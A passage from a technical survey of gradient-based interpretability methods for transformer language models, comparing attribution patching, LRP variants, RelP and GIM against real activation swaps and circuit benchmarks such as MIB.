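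Real swaps can also correct estimates for components that nobody swapped. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They allowed 256 swaps per layer, used a small, varied sample of them to find the median error, and added it to every unmeasured estimate. They used the remaining swaps on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to swap only the components with the largest estimates. The reduction was 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, the largest model in any of these studies.

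The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the largest estimates instead nearly doubled the average error on two of Gemma's three tasks.

The number of swaps needed depends strongly on the task. In a Gemma layer of 14,336 neurons, swapping only the largest estimates brought the total error below 1% of the total effect after 32 swaps for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for indirect objects and 5,664 for factual completion. Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. For average effects on factual completion, corrections learned on earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error in two Qwen models. But the same procedure raised the error by 52% for indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B, so a learned correction needs checking on each new task.

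### Why normalisation breaks the product

A transformer typically normalises the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer and again before the output. A function with two inputs shows the effect:

f = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²).

At (3, 4), the divisor is 5 and the output is 0.6. The derivatives are

∂f/∂x₁ = x₂² / 5³ = 16/125 = 0.128, and

∂f/∂x₂ = −x₁x₂ / 5³ = −12/125 = −0.096.

| Score at (3, 4) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
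|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| The same, with the divisor held at 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The products cancel because multiplying both inputs by the same positive number α leaves f unchanged. Since f(αx) = f(x), f is homogeneous of degree 0, and by Euler's theorem the products must add up to 0 × f(x) = 0. This is probably also why input times gradient failed to find the planted words in BERT. If the divisor is a constant 5, the function is x₁/5, which is linear, and its products add up to the output.

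In a transformer, the vector that enters the final normalisation is the sum of the token and position vectors and the outputs of all the attention heads and MLPs. Multiplying each part by the gradient at that point gives it a score, and these scores must add up to almost exactly zero. If one part gets a positive score, others must get negative scores, whatever they contributed to the answer.

Attribution patching does not use zero as its reference, so its estimates don't have to cancel, but they can still be wrong. Changing x₁ from 3 to −3 lowers the output from 0.6 to −0.6, a change of −1.2. The gradient-based estimate is −6 × 0.128 = −0.768. With a fixed divisor, the estimate is −6/5 = −1.2, which is exact because (3, 4) and (−3, 4) have the same length. Two prompts that differ only in the order of two names probably give residual-stream vectors of similar length. If so, a fixed divisor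 should be fairly accurate when researchers swap the whole vector.

### Input times a modified gradient

Ali and colleagues adapted layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to transformers in 2022 by treating the divisors and the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, instead passes relevance through the attention weights as well. RelP combines LRP rules with attribution patching.

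These methods can be run as a gradient calculation, though they look quite different from one. The documentation for LXT, a software library that implements AttnLRP, shows this for an MLP in *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* As in the earlier proof for LRP-z, the backward pass multiplies the signal at a hidden unit with total z and output φ(z) by the ratio φ(z)/z, instead of the slope φ′(z) that the chain rule would use. Multiplying the inputs by the resulting gradient gives the LRP scores.

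For ReLU, the ratio of output to input equals the slope, but many language models use SiLU, defined as z divided by (1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = −1, SiLU's ratio is 0.27 and its slope is 0.07. The method still needs only one backward pass, because the software only has to replace the slope with the ratio during that pass.

| Part of the model | Ordinary gradient | Modified gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Includes changes in the divisor | Divisor is constant |
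| Activation function | Slope φ′(z) | Ratio φ(z)/z |
| Two signals multiplied | Full derivative for each | Half of each |
| Attention weights | Includes changes in the weights | Constant (Ali and colleagues) or included (AttnLRP) |

The halving prevents double counting. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a query is 4X and a key is 5X. At X = 3, their product is 12 × 15 = 180, but input times gradient gives twice that, 360, because 20X² is homogeneous of degree 2.

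RelP multiplies a′ − a by this modified gradient. The table shows each method's correlation with real swaps for the eight models on indirect objects, with ordinary attribution patching before the slash and RelP after it.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
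| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 / 0.97 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 |

RelP was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, using the same number of model runs. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had already blamed normalisation for poor estimates. But RelP's correlations for the largest model, Qwen2-7B, were only 0.55 to 0.62.

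The rules do not guarantee this agreement, because the ratio φ(z)/z is the average slope between zero and z, while a swap moves the unit from z to some other value z′. DeepLIFT, with the second prompt as its reference, would use the average slope between z and z′, which is exact for that unit.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same modified product, but to estimate sensitivity. It averages each input's absolute relevance as a stand-in for the average squared gradient. These two averages can rank inputs differently unless the inputs have similar scales.

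### Scores for whole words

Edin and colleagues compared several methods for scoring the words in a text. Their own method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), holds the divisors fixed, halves the gradients of products and changes the gradient of the softmax. The averages below cover six datasets and five Llama and Qwen models. The first column shows how far the prediction fell without the highest-scored words, and the second shows how far it fell with only those words.

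| Method | Top words removed (higher is better) | Only top words kept (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.36 |

The two methods with modified gradients did much better than the rest. These are deletion tests, so they have the weaknesses described earlier, but the gap is large and appears in both columns.

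Edin and colleagues also removed each modification separately, using four of these models and Gemma-2-2B. The average score for removing the top words was 0.67 with the full method, 0.66 with the ordinary softmax gradient, 0.55 without fixed divisors and 0.36 without halving. Input times gradient scored 0.38 on the same models. Fixing the divisors therefore did not help without the halving, probably because every multiplication could then double the relevance passing through it.

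Fixing the divisors also helped some models more than others. For the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, letting the divisors change gave an equal or better result on all six datasets when the top words were removed.

According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method applied the LRP rules only to attention and left out the MLPs, so poor results for those versions may not apply to the complete method.

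### What a fixed part leaves out

In the normalisation example, holding the divisor at 5 gives x₂ a score of zero. But setting x₂ to zero would shrink the divisor and raise the output from 0.6 to 1, so the effect of x₂ is −0.4. The plain product, −0.384, is close to this. A fixed divisor therefore gives a better score for x₁ and a worse one for x₂. This may not matter when identifying which components put the answer into the residual stream, but predicting what happens when a component is removed requires including the change in the divisor.

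Fixing the attention weights leaves out more. Suppose a head copies the name "Jessica" because an earlier component changed the head's query to make it attend to that name. With fixed weights, the value vector gets credit for the name, but the earlier component gets none for directing the attention. Edin and colleagues make the same objection. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not fix the attention weights in their experiments, so their results don't measure how much doing so would reduce accuracy.

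A modified gradient is no longer the derivative of the model's output, so a small change to the input cannot confirm it. The choice of rules for modifying the gradient also depends on the architecture. Swapping activations inside the model and measuring the effect is therefore a more important check for these methods than for the ordinary gradient.

### Effects of several swaps together

Sometimes the gradient predicts a swap correctly and the swap itself is misleading. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens with the same value vector. If one token loses its weight, the softmax gives that weight to the other and the output stays the same. Edin and colleagues call this *attention self-repair*. If s_j is the weight of token *j*, a_j its score, and g_j the derivative of the output with respect to s_j, then

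∂f/∂a_j = s_j · Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k).

When all the tokens with sizeable attention weights have the same g, the gradient is close to zero because it depends on differences in g. Actually replacing one score also has almost no effect, but suppressing these tokens' scores together could change the output a lot. Edin and colleagues found this pattern in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. GIM spreads the attention weights more evenly in the backward pass, which approximates the effect of changing several scores together.

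The difference between single and joint effects matters when researchers look for circuits, because they remove many components at once. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, keeps the highest-scored connections and replaces the activations passing through the rest with those from another prompt. A method's score is the average performance of its circuits across different sizes, where 1 equals the full model's performance. The table shows some of Edin and colleagues' results.

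| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average of all 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Real swaps, one connection at a time | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | Not available |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.13 |

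On both Qwen tests, GIM produced better circuits than actually making the single swaps whose effects attribution patching is meant to estimate. But Zhang and Wang found that GIM's estimates for single attention heads were significantly worse than those from ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. For GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, the error was 55% for GIM and 18% for attribution patching. Both results make sense, because GIM is meant to estimate joint effects, while attribution patching is meant to estimate the effect of one swap.

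A circuit can score above 1 on *MIB* by leaving out components that work against the correct answer, so a high score does not mean that it reproduces the model. GIM did about as well as attribution patching with integrated gradients on a second measure, the distance between the circuit's performance and the full model's. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on *MIB*.

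Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The circuits found by RelP, which used a single backward pass, preserved about as much of the model's performance as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps.

These tests show whether a proposed circuit can do the task, but in an ordinary trained model nobody knows the correct circuit in advance. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) addresses this with partly synthetic transformers trained to contain a known circuit. As with the hand-built networks for molecules, a method that succeeds on these transformers may not succeed on models that learned their own circuits.
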